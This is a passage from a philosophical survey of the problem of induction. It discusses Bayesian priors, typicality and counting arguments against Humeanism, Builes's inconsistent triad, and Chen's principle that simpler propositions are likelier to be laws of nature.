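I think Huemer is right about the lamp, but the order of explanation is less clear in other cases. If Sue drove fast because she had to arrive in 70 minutes, the time available explains her speed. More seriously, he assumes in his calculation that the chance of A never changes. Suppose the process has one chance of producing A this year and another next year, and we treat all combinations of the two alike. Then a thousand As this year are no evidence about next year, and the probability of A on the first occasion next year is 1/2. Each chance would explain that year's results, so indifference about what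 is basic does not exclude this. Huemer sets aside artificial properties like "grue" at the start of his argument, but he needs a reason to set aside changing chances too.

### Coherence and the choice of prior

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, thinks the problem of induction disappears if we require inductive reasoning only to be coherent, not to establish truths. He follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who regarded probability as an extension of deductive logic to cases where we have incomplete information. On this view, Bayes' theorem is a requirement of consistency. The probability that A and B are both true must be the same whether we calculate it starting from A or from B, and the theorem follows from that. We only have to revise our beliefs consistently, without assuming that nature is uniform. If the sun fails to rise tomorrow, we can use the same theorem to revise our beliefs.

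Costa also criticises a statistical method that gives a law a "confidence" of 1 while every result conforms to it, and 0 after the first exception. He objects that we can use this method to decide when to act as if the law were true, but it doesn't explain why we should believe it. He objects similarly to Jeffreys's positive prior, which "solves the arithmetic but not the logic" because the data do not determine how large it should be.

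The complaint about Jeffreys also applies to Costa's own approach. Someone who gives equal probability to every sequence is coherent and follows Bayes' theorem, but never learns anything about the future from the past. Costa admits that choosing priors takes judgement, and says that under broad conditions coherent beliefs approach the truth in the long run. But, as Huemer points out, theorems of this kind exclude some coherent priors from the start, including the sceptic's. They also don't guarantee agreement after any particular finite amount of data.

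Costa's account of laws contains a further tension. He endorses a rule that we should never give an empirical hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change our minds about it. But he applies Jaynes's approach to the sunrise using Laplace's formula, whose uniform prior gives a probability of 0 to the hypothesis that the sun always rises. To follow his rule, he would have to give that hypothesis a positive prior, as Jeffreys did.

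### Doing without a prior

Martin and colleagues try to avoid choosing a prior, partly because of an argument that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. Popper and Miller took the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence to be "the hypothesis is true or the evidence is false", and proved that evidence always makes this less probable. In the worked example with a prior of 0.01, the probability of "the law is true or the 1,000 samples did not all succeed" falls from 0.999 to 0.91 when they all succeed. Popper and Miller concluded that probability does not support induction.

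It is hard to see why that statement should represent what the law implies about other gold. The statement was almost certain at the start only because 1,000 successes in a row were so unlikely. In the same example, the evidence raises the probability that the next sample succeeds from 0.505 to 0.9999 without entailing that it will. Several philosophers and statisticians rejected Popper and Miller's argument soon after it appeared.

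Martin and colleagues give each value of θ a degree of *possibility* instead of a probability. This is the probability, if θ is the true chance, of a result that fits θ no better than the actual result. After ten successes in ten trials, a chance of 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42, while chances of 0.99 and 1 both have a possibility of 1. The *support* for a hypothesis is 1 minus the highest possibility of any chance that would make it false. The hypothesis that θ is at least 0.733 has support of about 0.95, because every lower chance has a possibility of 0.05 or less.

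The method guarantees that, if the assumptions about the trials are correct, the true chance will get a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of cases. It also gives a probability that the next trial will succeed. After ten successes, this probability lies between the 0.917 given by Laplace's rule and the 0.955 given by another standard prior, also due to Jeffreys.

An exact law, by contrast, gets zero support after any run of successes, because the hypothesis that θ is exactly 1 remains fully possible, but so do chances very slightly below 1. Zero support is more appealing than zero probability because it doesn't imply that the law is false, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe the law either. Similarly, if the method includes both swan hypotheses, both remain fully possible after we observe any number of white swans in Raleigh, and neither gets any support. Martin and colleagues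 don't rank the two hypotheses at all, which avoids a ranking that comes entirely from the priors.

Their predictions also depend on the assumption that the chance of success is the same in every trial, and they state that the experiment does not change from one trial to the next. Anyone who accepts this about gold can use this year's samples to predict next year's without choosing a prior. But Hume's sceptic was asking whether next year's gold will behave like this year's.

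## How strongly prior probabilities must favour a regular world

There are vastly more ways for next year's gold to behave irregularly than for it to go on melting at 1,064 °C. Critics of Humeanism argue from this kind of counting that a Humean should expect chaos, because most of the possible mosaics that match our world's past become chaotic later. Bhogal traces the argument to Foster's *Induction, explanation, and natural necessity* (1982). To resist it, a Humean has to give regular mosaics more credence than their number alone would justify. How much more depends on which alternatives they are compared with.

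### Counting mosaics

Suppose a world is a string of 0s and 1s, and every digit so far has been 0. The next 30 digits can go 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion, and only one is all 0s. Only a small share of the others follow a different pattern. Filomeno, in *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?*, cites the result that among long strings of any given length, fewer than one in a million can be printed by a computer program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. There are too few programs that short to print more.

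Pruss (2020), in *humeans should be kenneth pearceans*, argues that if something outside the physical world explains its order, "the mere counting of worlds does nothing". Counts of mosaics also determine what we should expect only if every mosaic deserves the same credence. Humeans can question where such probabilities come from. On a common Humean view, objective probabilities belong to the best system, so these probabilities summarise the actual mosaic and don't measure how likely it was to exist.

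Filomeno answers that the probabilities are the credences of an ideally rational person who does not yet know which mosaic is actual. Humeans think that any rearrangement of the mosaic is possible, so this person knows what all the possibilities are and has no reason to favour any of them. Filomeno also uses Richard Pettigrew's argument that equal credences limit how inaccurate the person can be. Suppose there are two possibilities and we measure her inaccuracy by adding the squares of her errors. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, her inaccuracy is 0.5 whichever possibility is true. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.02 if the first is true but 1.62 if the second is.

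Giving every string the same credence protects against the worst case, but Barnett and Li showed that nobody who does so can learn from experience. Filomeno sets this problem aside, since he only wants to show that the world's order needs an explanation. But because the problem affects everyone, equal credences are a poor starting point for an argument that Humeans in particular can't learn.

### Typical worlds have no laws

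Lazarovici (2020), in *Typicality as a Way of Reasoning in Physics and Metaphysics*, tries to do without exact probabilities. He calls a feature typical if nearly all the possibilities have it, as nearly all real numbers are irrational, and he argues that typical Humean worlds have no laws. In his simplest model, a world is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and a law is a finite program that prints the whole string. The program doesn't have to be short. His argument goes as follows:

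- We could put all the finite programs in a numbered list, so there are only countably many of them.
- Each program prints at most one string, so at most countably many worlds have laws.
- No numbered list could include every infinite string, so there are uncountably many worlds.
- Almost all worlds therefore have no law.

Lazarovici extends this to deterministic laws of physics. At most countably many laws that humans could state fit everything that has happened so far, and each allows only one future given that past. Humeans allow uncountably many futures. He assumes that any reasonable measure of sets of worlds gives a single world a size of zero, even when we hold the past fixed, so a law that has held so far will typically fail at some point. The proof does not cover finite mosaics, and he admits that his argument about probabilistic laws is less rigorous.

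Lazarovici holds that if a theory makes an important feature of our world atypical, we should look for a further explanation or, failing that, give up the theory. This is not a prediction of chaos. His example is Leibniz, who denied that minds and bodies affect each other and so had to suppose that God had arranged for them to match. Lazarovici thinks it would have been absurd to say that they just happened to match, and no better to say that the mosaic just happens to be lawful.

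### Governing laws can be disorderly too

Bhogal thinks Humeans can answer the counting argument fairly easily, because most possible governing laws would also produce chaotic-looking mosaics. Chen, for example, puts no restriction on the form of fundamental laws, so on that view a law could presumably specify a patternless string digit by digit.

Lazarovici doubts that most non-Humeans have to allow such laws. He also points out that a small change to a lawful mosaic usually leaves it without laws, while a small change to a simple law usually leaves a simple law. His main answer is that the non-Humeans he has in mind believe in the particular laws physicists discover, rather than in some laws or other, and that an orderly world is not atypical given those laws. He treats why we have those laws as a separate question, which may have no answer.

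Non-Humeans choose which laws to believe in by looking at how orderly the world is, so letting them build those laws into their theory before counting makes it rather easy for the count to favour them. Oppy makes a similar complaint in a review of Foster's *The Divine Lawmaker*. Foster explains the regularities by God's free choice, but Oppy objects that nothing explains why God chose these regularities rather than others, so Foster has only replaced one unexplained fact with another.

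### The inconsistent triad

Builes gives an argument that does not require equal credences. He imagines that God shows you two books, each describing a possible world in full detail, and tells you that one describes the actual world. The books agree about the past and present, so your evidence fits both equally well, but in one of them the world later becomes irregular. You might favour the regular world by 60 to 40, or 90 to 10, but Builes thinks you shouldn't have to be certain of it.

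He calls the principle behind this Weak Regularity. Someone satisfies it if, for any two completely specific possible worlds that both entail her evidence, she is not certain which is actual on the supposition that one of them is. He then argues that three plausible premises contradict each other:

1. It is rationally permissible to satisfy Weak Regularity.
2. Suppose physics is complete. Billions of years have passed without a single exception to some simple deterministic laws, L, and every physicist accepts them. Given this evidence, one should not give L a credence of zero. So one should also not give zero credence, on the supposition that the universe began in some exactly specified state, to the one world that began in that state and obeys L.
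3. For any initial segment of a world, there are uncountably many possible worlds that match it exactly and then diverge.

As an example of the third premise, for every real number from 0 to 10 there seems to be a possible world just like ours up to now in which the next apple to drop accelerates at exactly that many metres per second squared.

### How the proof works

Call the world that obeys L the regular world, and hold the evidence and the initial state fixed. The proof then has five steps:

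1. By the third premise, the regular world has uncountably many rivals.
2. By the first premise, it is permissible to give every rival some credence relative to the regular world. The ratio can be as small as we like and can differ from one rival to another, but it can't be zero.
3. Put the rivals whose ratio is above 1/10 in one group, those above 1/100 in another, those above 1/1,000 in another, and so on. Every rival belongs to at least one group. If all the groups were finite, we could number the rivals group by group, and there would be only countably many. So at least one group is infinite.
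4. Suppose it is the group with ratios above 1/100. If we consider only the regular world and *k* of these rivals, the regular world's credence is below 1/(1 + *k*/100).
5. We can make *k* as large as we like, so the regular world's credence must be zero. Bringing back the rivals we left out can't raise it. This contradicts the second premise.

If each rival has exactly 1/100 of the regular world's credence, the numbers are:

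| Rivals | Credence in the regular world |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1/2 |
| 10,000 | 1/101, or about 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/10,001, or about 0.0001 |
| No limit | 0 |

A stronger bias towards the regular world only increases the number of rivals needed to produce this result. If we gave each rival a millionth of the credence we gave the regular world, a million rivals would reduce our credence in the regular world to 1/2, and infinitely many would still reduce it to zero.

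Builes notes that the proof also works for countably many rivals, provided that infinitely many of them deserve the same probability relative to the law. Suppose a law could lapse on any future day, and we think a lapse on any given day is a millionth as probable as the law never lapsing. If there are infinitely many future days, our credence that the law is permanent must be zero. To keep it above zero, we have to think lapses less and less probable the further in the future they are.

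### Dogmatists, Skeptics and Rationalists

Builes calls people who reject the first premise Dogmatists. They include many philosophers who favour simple, natural or explanatory hypotheses, and he thinks rejecting the premise is perhaps the most natural choice for a committed Humean. He objects that Dogmatists must be completely certain of one world over another when no evidence favours it.

Skeptics reject the second premise. Builes thinks they more or less give up on science, and compares their position to saying that induction is no better than counter-induction. That goes too far, because a Skeptic in his sense can still make predictions, though not believe in exact laws. Laplace's rule, for example, makes another success almost certain after a long run of them, while giving the exact law no probability. Builes's proof concerns one exactly specified world, and doesn't determine how to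 divide our credence between worlds where apples fall almost as expected and worlds where they fly upwards.

Rationalists reject the third premise. Descartes might have done so, since he thought reason alone shows that there is a perfect God, who would not deceive us. Most present-day non-Humeans can't, because they believe in governing laws or necessitation in *our* world but don't deny that other possible worlds lack them. A few, including Alexander Bird, think the actual laws hold in every possible world. Builes worries that they may need induction to find out that those laws are regular.

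### Are irregular worlds really possible?

Builes himself thinks we should at least try to be Rationalists. He begins with the idea that we learn from physics what properties do, but not what they are like in themselves. We know that opposite electric charges attract, but not what charge is apart from such effects. He compares charge with pain, which makes people avoid things but also feels a certain way. Imagining an apple rising for no reason is like watching a film that shows what people do but not what they feel. We leave out the inner nature of the apple and its surroundings, so we have not imagined a complete world and can't conclude that such a world is possible.

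These inner natures might have powers built into them, as pain seems to make us avoid it because of how it feels. The powers might also all be regular. Exhaustion doesn't make people stay in bed on Mondays and jump out of bed on Tuesdays, and Builes finds it hard to see how any inner nature could produce such a power. If inner natures have only regular powers, only regular worlds are possible. He calls this hypothesis Regular, and contrasts it with Plenitude, the orthodox view that every arrangement of events we can coherently conceive is possible. He claims only that reasoning alone can't rule Regular out, not that it is likely.

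The proposal depends on what "regular" means. Builes suggests that all possible worlds may obey conservation laws. Like Ellis, he thinks that powers fixed by a thing's nature can't depend on the date, and Emmy Noether's results connect laws that stay the same over time with the conservation of energy. He also suggests that change may have to be continuous, or even smooth in the mathematical sense.

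The third premise would still be true if we assumed only that motion is smooth. A particle could stay still until noon and then be *c* × e^(−1/*t*) metres away *t* seconds after noon. This motion is smooth even at noon, whatever the value of *c*, so uncountably many smooth futures share the same past. Conservation laws would exclude some of these futures, but many different laws of force conserve energy, and some may differ only under conditions that have not yet occurred.

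### A grid of black and white squares

Builes shows how his approach could work with a grid of ten columns and ten rows, where each square is black or white and the columns represent successive times. In the first five columns, the top two squares are black and the rest are white. In this example, Regular says that every column must look like the first. Here is the probability that the pattern continues to the end:

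| View | Possible worlds | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Humean | All 2¹⁰⁰ grids | 0.0000000000000009 |
| Usual non-Humean | The same grids, plus a law-governed version of each of the 2¹⁰ regular ones | 0.000000000000002 |
| Builes | Either the 2¹⁰ regular grids or all 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.999999 |

The first two rows give every world the same probability. Builes instead gives Regular a starting probability of one in a million and Plenitude the rest, then divides each probability equally among the worlds that hypothesis allows. If Regular is true, there are only 1,024 possible grids, so the first five columns had a probability of 1/1,024. If Plenitude is true, their probability was 1/2⁵⁰, about a trillion times smaller. This difference easily outweighs Regular's low starting probability.

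Filomeno thinks the counting argument is no threat to non-Humeans, because they don't treat the whole history of the world as a brute fact. On Builes's figures, non-Humeans do hardly better than Humeans, but they could copy his method by first giving some credence to there being governing laws and then dividing that credence among the possible worlds. Huemer does something similar when he applies indifference to chances rather than sequences.

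A Humean could get the same figures by giving a one-in-a-million credence to the claim that all the columns are alike. Builes adds a reason for doing this. We are unsure which worlds are possible, and it isn't biased to give less credence to a world that may be impossible. A Humean who is sure that every grid is possible can't use this reason.

Builes also considers a hypothesis called Half-Regular, on which the first five columns must be alike but anything can happen afterwards. It fits the observed columns as well as Regular does. If the two start out equally probable, the chance that the pattern continues is only about one half. Builes replies that Half-Regular is arbitrary, since there is no reason for the necessity to end after five columns rather than seven. He accepts that a contingent law might lapse, as Beebee imagined, but thinks it much less plausible that what is *possible* could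 change in this way. As far as he knows, no philosopher has defended a view like Half-Regular.

Even if that is right, Builes now relies on a prior preference that no observation of the first five columns could support. He says that his approach is far from complete and that he has not extended it to apples or sunrises.

### When certainty between two worlds is reasonable

The first premise is more doubtful than it looks. Only countably many worlds can have a credence above zero, because fewer than 100 can have a credence above 1/100, fewer than 1,000 can have one above 1/1,000, and so on. If the regular world has a credence above zero, uncountably many of its rivals must have a credence of zero. So someone may think the regular world very unlikely and still violate Weak Regularity.

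For example, suppose a machine has a 1% chance of printing exactly 0.5, and otherwise picks at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1. On the supposition that it prints either 0.5 or one other number named in advance, we should be certain that it prints 0.5, because it has no chance of printing the other number. This doesn't make us dogmatic about 0.5, because without that supposition we should still doubt that the machine will print it.

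The story of the two books makes such certainty seem worse than it is, because what we should believe depends on how God chose the books. Suppose an assistant sees what the machine has printed and copies it onto a card. She then writes 0.5 on a second card, or a random number if the first card has 0.5 on it. When she shows us both cards in no particular order, we should still think there is only a 1% chance that the machine printed 0.5, because we would have seen 0.5 and a random number either way. Similarly, someone who gives the regular world a credence of 1% can still doubt it after God shows her the true book and a decoy. She becomes certain of it only if God chose both books without regard to which was true, and then told her that one of them was true.

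Builes can reply that we know how the machine works, but not why an exact law should have even a 1% chance. Dogmatists also face a difficulty in rejecting the first premise. The premise is only that satisfying Weak Regularity is *permissible*, so they must say that rationality requires us to violate Weak Regularity. Loewer can't say this, because he thinks Humeans may expect order but don't have to. He would have to weaken the second premise instead, and allow a rational person to give completed physics no credence.

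A Dogmatist can follow Jeffreys in giving positive priors to exact laws. We can state only countably many laws, so each can have some credence. In the model with strings, suppose we give half of our credence to the laws, including one millionth of our total credence to "always 0", and spread the other half evenly over all the strings. After thirty 0s, less than one two-billionth of our original credence remains from the evenly spread half. "Always 0" is then more than 2,000 times as probable as the hypothesis that the digits follow no law.

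A law therefore needs only a small prior to prevail over lawless worlds. Part of the preference for short laws is also unavoidable. There are only finitely many laws of any given length, and our credences in them can't add up to more than 1, so sufficiently long laws must all get very little credence. But this doesn't determine how to rank shorter laws, such as "always 0" and "0 for the first thousand digits, then 1". After thirty 0s, the ratio of our credences in these two laws is the same as at the start. To end up 99% sure that the digits will always be 0, we have to begin with at least 99 times as much credence in that law as in all the laws combined that agree with it so far and change later. Anyone who says that rationality requires this must explain why a law that changes later deserves so much less credence.

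## Simplicity as a guide to which propositions are laws

Most people would say that they don't take the rule "0 for the first thousand digits, then 1" seriously because it is more complicated than "always 0". Chen thinks this is a good reason. He argues that simplicity is a basic guide to what the laws are, and that Humeans need it as much as non-Humeans do. His argument starts from the fact that many different laws would fit our evidence.

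### Three recipes for rival laws

Chen models his recipes for constructing rivals to a scientific theory on proposals from the philosophy of physics. He wants these rivals to be less extravagant than the ones philosophers often invent by supposing that a demon deceives us. He calls two sets of laws empirically equivalent if both are compatible with every observation that people will actually make.

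One way to construct a rival theory is to move something out of the world's contents and into its laws. In Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the contents are charged particles and an electromagnetic field, and the laws are a few short equations for how the field changes and how it pushes the particles. The rival theory has no field, and its laws are the same equations plus an enormous extra law that specifies, for every place and time, the value the field would have had there. The particles move exactly as they do in Maxwell's theory. We read an instrument by looking at the position of something made of particles, such as a pointer on a dial, so we could not tell the two theories apart by any reading.

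Another recipe changes which possible worlds a law permits. Einstein's equation, the central law of general relativity, permits every spacetime that satisfies it. If we add a few spacetimes that violate the equation to the permitted set, or remove a few other than our own, we get a different law that still permits our world. If we remove every world except our own, the resulting law fixes every detail of history. This recipe is for non-Humeans, who think the laws could differ while the mosaic stayed the same.

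For Humeans, Chen changes the mosaic instead. Suppose general relativity belongs to the best system for our mosaic and is deterministic there, so that events elsewhere fix the number of particles in a certain region of a distant galaxy. Now imagine a mosaic that differs from ours only in the number of particles in that region, which nobody ever observes. General relativity is false of that mosaic, so its best system must be different, and probably more complicated. Our evidence does not show which of the two mosaics we live in.

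*Contact with the Nomic* (Earman and Roberts 2005) discusses the complaint that some supposed alternatives to a theory can't be stated without relying on the original. This complaint can be made about these rivals, because nobody could write out the enormous law of the field-free theory. We can only describe it as giving whatever values the field would have had. But a law might hold even if nobody could write it down, and anyone confident in the usual theory must give little credence to there being a law of this kind. The recipes show that this low credence does not come from the observations.

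### Why simpler theories can't always be likelier to be true

When two theories fit the evidence, the simpler one isn't always more likely to be true. Wrinch and Jeffreys gave simple laws higher prior probabilities, and Popper objected that this can contradict the rules of probability. For example, the hypothesis that some measurements lie on a straight line, y = a + bx, is simpler than the hypothesis that they lie on a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx². But a straight line is such a curve with c equal to zero. If the first hypothesis is true, so is the second, and therefore the first can't be more probable.

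Chen gives an example from physics. Let GR be the claim that our world satisfies Einstein's equation. Let GR+ be the weaker claim that our world either satisfies the equation or is one of several other spacetimes, which have nothing in common and must be described one by one. GR+ is true in every world where GR is true, so GR cannot be more probable than GR+. But GR is simpler, so simpler theories are not always more probable.

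A defender of Wrinch and Jeffreys can make the hypotheses mutually exclusive, for example by requiring that c is not zero. The line can then be more probable than the curve. In Leah Henderson's related proposal, theories represent different general principles, so they compete even when one permits every world that the other does. These are reasonable ways to compare curves, but they change the question, since the probability that GR+ is true is not the probability that GR+ is true and GR is false.

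### Likelier to be a law

Chen keeps the question and changes what simplicity is a guide to. According to his principle of nomic simplicity, if other things are equal, simpler propositions have a higher prior probability of *being laws*. Someone who accepts it could have these credences:

| Credence that the proposition is | GR | GR+ |
|---|---:|---:|
| true | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| a law | 0.25 | 0.001 |
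| true but not a law | 0.05 | 0.309 |

These numbers are coherent. Neither proposition is more likely to be a law than to be true, and GR is no more likely to be true than GR+. Yet GR is 250 times as likely as GR+ to be a law. Most of the 0.31 probability that GR+ is true comes from the possibility that GR is the law, in which case GR+ is true only because GR is.

The repair works only if some consequences of laws are not themselves laws. Otherwise GR+ would be a law whenever GR was, and its probability would have to rise from 0.001 to at least 0.25. Chen therefore applies the principle only to fundamental laws. That restriction is reasonable, but "all gold melts at 1,064 °C" is not a fundamental law, so the principle can support it only indirectly, through the physics of gold atoms.

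The same repair can be applied to inference to the best explanation (IBE). Suppose A is a very good explanation of something, B is a fairly good one and Q is absurd. "A or Q" is a worse explanation than B, which is worse than A. If better explanations were always more probable, A would be more probable than "A or Q". But that's impossible, because "A or Q" is true whenever A is. Chen, who credits this extension to Ned Hall, suggests that a better hypothesis is more likely *to be the explanation*. This also partly answers van Fraassen's complaint that informative theories are less likely to be true, because a vague theory can be more likely to be true and still be less likely to be the explanation.

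### How strong the preference must be

The principle only compares laws. It does not specify how much likelier the simpler one is, and a small difference would not justify believing any of them. Suppose a simple law has a credence of 0.002 and each of 998 more complicated rivals has a credence of 0.001. The simple law is twice as likely as any rival, as the principle requires, but it is still almost certainly false.

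More evidence won't always help. A law that permits only one world makes everything in that world certain, including our evidence. General relativity permits a huge variety of worlds, so it may make exactly this evidence very improbable. If that probability is one in a million, the evidence favours the single-world law by a factor of a million. Suppose general relativity had a prior probability of 0.25 of being a law. It would end up 100 times as probable as all the single-world laws that fit our evidence put together only if the combined prior of those laws was one in 400 million.

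Chen uses rivals of this kind against Henderson's suggestion that simpler theories may not need higher prior probabilities because evidence often supports them more strongly. He is right that some rivals make the evidence at least as probable as the simpler theory does, so only their priors can count against them. But he also thinks we should be *highly* confident that the actual law is the one that does best on simplicity and the other virtues, and this does not follow from a principle that only ranks laws. He could adopt a stronger principle that steeply penalizes complexity, but this would make him more vulnerable to Builes's charge of bias.

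### What the principle would support

Chen rejected the uniformity principle and concluded that induction needs simple laws rather than unchanging ones. According to the principle of nomic simplicity, we should expect simple laws, which we could hope to discover from a small part of the universe.

He illustrates the difference between simplicity and uniformity with the Mandelbrot set, a shape made of points on a plane. Each point corresponds to a complex number c, which has two parts, just as a point has two coordinates. To test a point, we start with 0 and repeatedly square the result and add c. The point belongs to the set if the numbers never grow beyond a limit. If c is −1, we get 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, so −1 belongs. If c is 1, we get 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 and ever larger numbers, so 1 does not belong. The resulting shape is endlessly detailed, and its parts resemble the whole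 without quite repeating it.

Chen imagines a two-dimensional world where matter forms this pattern and the rule is the only law. The world looks far from uniform, and apart from a mirror symmetry, its law lacks the symmetries physicists usually look for. But its inhabitants could work out the rule from one part of the pattern and infer the rest. He concludes that symmetry is useful mainly as a sign of simplicity, and that a simple law without symmetry can be better than a complicated law that has it.

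Simplicity also bears on explanation. In the Mandelbrot world, a law that listed the position of every piece of matter would guarantee the pattern but would not help anyone understand it, while the short rule does help. Non-Humeans who allow laws to take any form therefore need a reason to expect laws that explain things. Humeans need a similar reason, since the best summary of some mosaics is as long as a full description. The principle gives both groups a reason to expect good explanations, though it does not explain why our world has simple laws.

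It also counts against at least one proposal that some physicists take seriously, superdeterminism. Experiments on pairs of particles give results that seem to require an influence between distant places. Superdeterminism explains them without such an influence, by supposing that the particles' properties were correlated all along with the measurements experimenters would later choose. In an earlier draft, Chen points out that experimenters could choose their measurements using the digits of π or the letters in Act V of *Hamlet*, and the correlation would have to hold in every case. He doubts that any simple law could arrange this. He has no proof, but defenders of superdeterminism still need to provide such a law.

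### Can it do without a justification?

The principle is not true by definition, and we can't establish it by observation. Chen gives two arguments for accepting it anyway. The first is that we seem justified in preferring ordinary electromagnetism to the field-free theory, and the main difference between them is that ordinary electromagnetism is simpler, so simplicity must be a legitimate guide. The second is that science depends on induction, which, as Hume showed, nobody can justify without circularity. We therefore have to accept something without further justification, just as we trust our senses and dismiss the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving us, and Chen thinks the simplicity of laws is a good candidate.

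The principle concerns what we should believe, and it applies even if the actual laws are complicated. In that case we would reason well and still be wrong. Chen considers an alternative rule that tells us to expect simple laws only if the laws *are* simple. That rule would never mislead us, but we would have to know whether the laws were simple before we could tell whether it applied.

Both of Chen's arguments address people who already think we can be justified in believing in laws. Van Fraassen could agree that physicists prefer the ordinary theory of electromagnetism, and say they prefer it because it is easier to use. Chen replies, correctly, that nomic realists can't say this, but that shows only that they need the principle. We do have to start somewhere, but we could instead take it as basic that events are orderly, without mentioning laws.

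*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports finding no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Chen's principle is about lawhood rather than truth, but he accepts that it has no deeper foundation either.

Statisticians have theorems that connect one kind of simplicity with successful prediction. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that these theorems are about *sets* of hypotheses. A set is simple in the relevant sense if there are possible data that none of its hypotheses would fit. The set of straight lines is simple in this sense, because no straight line can separate good mangoes from bad ones on a graph of colour and softness if the two kinds are thoroughly mixed up. So if some line does separate a large sample, it will probably work well for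 other mangoes too. The theorems assume that new cases come at random from the same source as the old ones, which Hume would have questioned.

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single hypothesis, which is what Chen's principle concerns. They worry that the word "simplicity" can make a substantial assumption look like an application of an established method. Their main subject is machine learning, where some systems predict well even though they fit their training data perfectly, and they consider whether Chen's principle could help explain this. They distinguish the principle from the claim that the world *is* simple, which they find hard to believe when stated so generally. The distinction is fair, but someone who follows the principle as confidently as Chen recommends will end up believing that the world has simple laws.

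*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. If a preference for simplicity works only where the subject matter is simple, then any argument for the preference must assume what it was supposed to show. The preference can still be defended more modestly, as good method relative to the set of hypotheses a researcher has chosen. That may be enough for a statistician, but a believer in laws also needs a reason to think the true law is in the set.

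### What counts as simple

Richard Swinburne proposed a principle like Chen's in 1997, though his was about truth. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) objects that Swinburne left "simplicity" imprecise. The same objection applies to Chen, who says there is no single measure of simplicity. A law can be simple because it is short, has few adjustable numbers, uses unified concepts, or has consequences that a short computer program can generate. A law that is simple in one of these ways may be complex in another.

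Chen thinks we can live with this, as we do in ethics. It can be hard to weigh one moral consideration against another, but helping a neighbour is clearly better than torturing the neighbour's cat. Likewise, ordinary electromagnetism is clearly simpler than the field-free theory. He also points to work on randomness, where mathematicians began with a vague idea of a random sequence and defined it in several ways, for example as one that no program much shorter than the sequence can produce, or one that no gambler could profit from predicting. Under idealised conditions the definitions turned out to be equivalent. For finite sequences some vagueness remains, since "much shorter" has no exact meaning, but the idea is still useful.

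This answer works well for the artificial rivals but is less helpful with theories that physicists actually disagree about. Abrahão and Arroyo (2023), in *Nomic realism, simplicity, and the simplicity bubble effect*, discuss two interpretations of quantum mechanics. In the first, a system in several states at once spontaneously collapses into one of them, which requires two new constants of nature. In the second, there is no collapse, and every outcome occurs, each in a different branch of reality. The second has simpler equations but many more worlds. Chen's principle favours it if we count only laws, though we might reasonably want to count worlds too.

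Simplicity also depends on the language we use, as "grue" shows. Chen therefore adds that laws should be informative and use natural terms, so we again have to find out which terms are natural.

### The simplicity bubble

Abrahão and Arroyo doubt that simplicity alone could justify belief in laws, even if we agreed on how to measure it. They rely on a mathematical result about computer programs that learn from data and prefer simple hypotheses. According to this result, once the available data set is large enough, there is a non-negligible probability that such a program will mistake a hypothesis that fits only the available data for the one that would do best on all possible data. They call this the "simplicity bubble effect". It can happen even when some formal theory accounts for all the possible data, and the preference for simplicity helps to cause it.

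A physicist in the same position would have a simple law that fitted all the data so far, but no assurance that it would fit future data. Abrahão and Arroyo conclude that we need further assumptions about how the world generates our data. They offer the extension from learning programs to laws of nature only as a "working hypothesis".

Chen can reply that he does not claim that simplicity guarantees success or treat it as the only guide. He can also reply that the effect would be a problem for his view only if it were likely in worlds with simple laws, since those are the worlds he thinks we should expect. But these replies concede that a preference for simple hypotheses helps us find the truth only if the world is of a suitable kind, and that Chen's principle is itself an assumption about what kind of world to expect.

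### Do Humeans have better access to laws?

Earman and Roberts argue that anyone who thinks that laws are objective and that we can have empirical grounds for believing in them should be a Humean. For any theory on which some generalisation L is a law, we can construct a rival that agrees with it about everything else, but on which L is true without being a law. If Humeanism is false, they argue, no evidence could favour either theory over the other. Evidence could support only what the two have in common, so we could never have empirical grounds for believing that L is a law.

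Their example resembles a real case in physics. Two of Maxwell's four equations describe how electric and magnetic fields change. The other two constrain the fields at each moment, and if these constraints hold at one time, the equations of change ensure that they always hold. On one theory, perhaps all four equations are laws. On a second, perhaps only the equations of change are laws, and the other two hold because they happened to hold once. The second theory does not involve a cosmic coincidence, since its laws explain why the constraints continue to hold.

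Earman and Roberts accept that we may believe things that go beyond our evidence, so this is not an argument for inductive scepticism. If we believe that gold will always melt at 1,064 °C, we risk finding out next year that we were wrong. But if L is true and we wrongly add that it is a law in the non-Humean sense, we could never discover our mistake. Following van Fraassen, they think science does not license such "pointless epistemic risks". A Humean takes no such risk, because on the Humean view whether L is a law depends on facts that observers could in principle detect.

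Chen answers that this advantage would matter only to someone who could observe the whole mosaic. Humeans can observe only a small part of it, and only imprecisely, so they must first use simplicity and other virtues to guess the law, and then infer that the mosaic is one of those for which that law is the best summary. Since non-Humeans make the same guess, he concludes that neither side has better access to laws, a claim he calls the epistemic parity thesis.

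The field-free theory is his best example. If our world contains only particles, its best system may include the enormous extra law, and a Humean who believes in the electromagnetic field will be wrong about both the mosaic and the laws. No instrument reading would reveal the mistake. So if science forbids risking errors that nothing could reveal, Humeans may have to give up their belief in fields. Earman and Roberts could reply that reliable instruments detect fields and that the instruments' readings count as evidence. But whether an instrument reliably detects fields depends on which theory is true.

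Even so, non-Humeans take a risk that Humeans don't. Once we have inferred the mosaic, a Humean can work out the laws from it, while a non-Humean still has to decide whether all four of Maxwell's equations are laws or only two. Simplicity doesn't clearly settle this, because two laws make a shorter list but four are more informative. Chen points out that non-Humeans can assign zero probability to all the extra possibilities their view allows, which would give both sides the same credence in each law. Probability theory permits this, but non-Humeans would need a reason to be certain that a perfect regularity is never an accident, when the possibility of such accidents is part of what separates them from Humeans.

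Smithson's oracle argument raises a further difficulty for non-Humeans. If physicists would go on working as before after learning that nothing governs the mosaic, their practice does not depend on the non-Humeans' extra claim that something does. That would not show that the claim is false, but it would make it harder to say that scientific method supports it.

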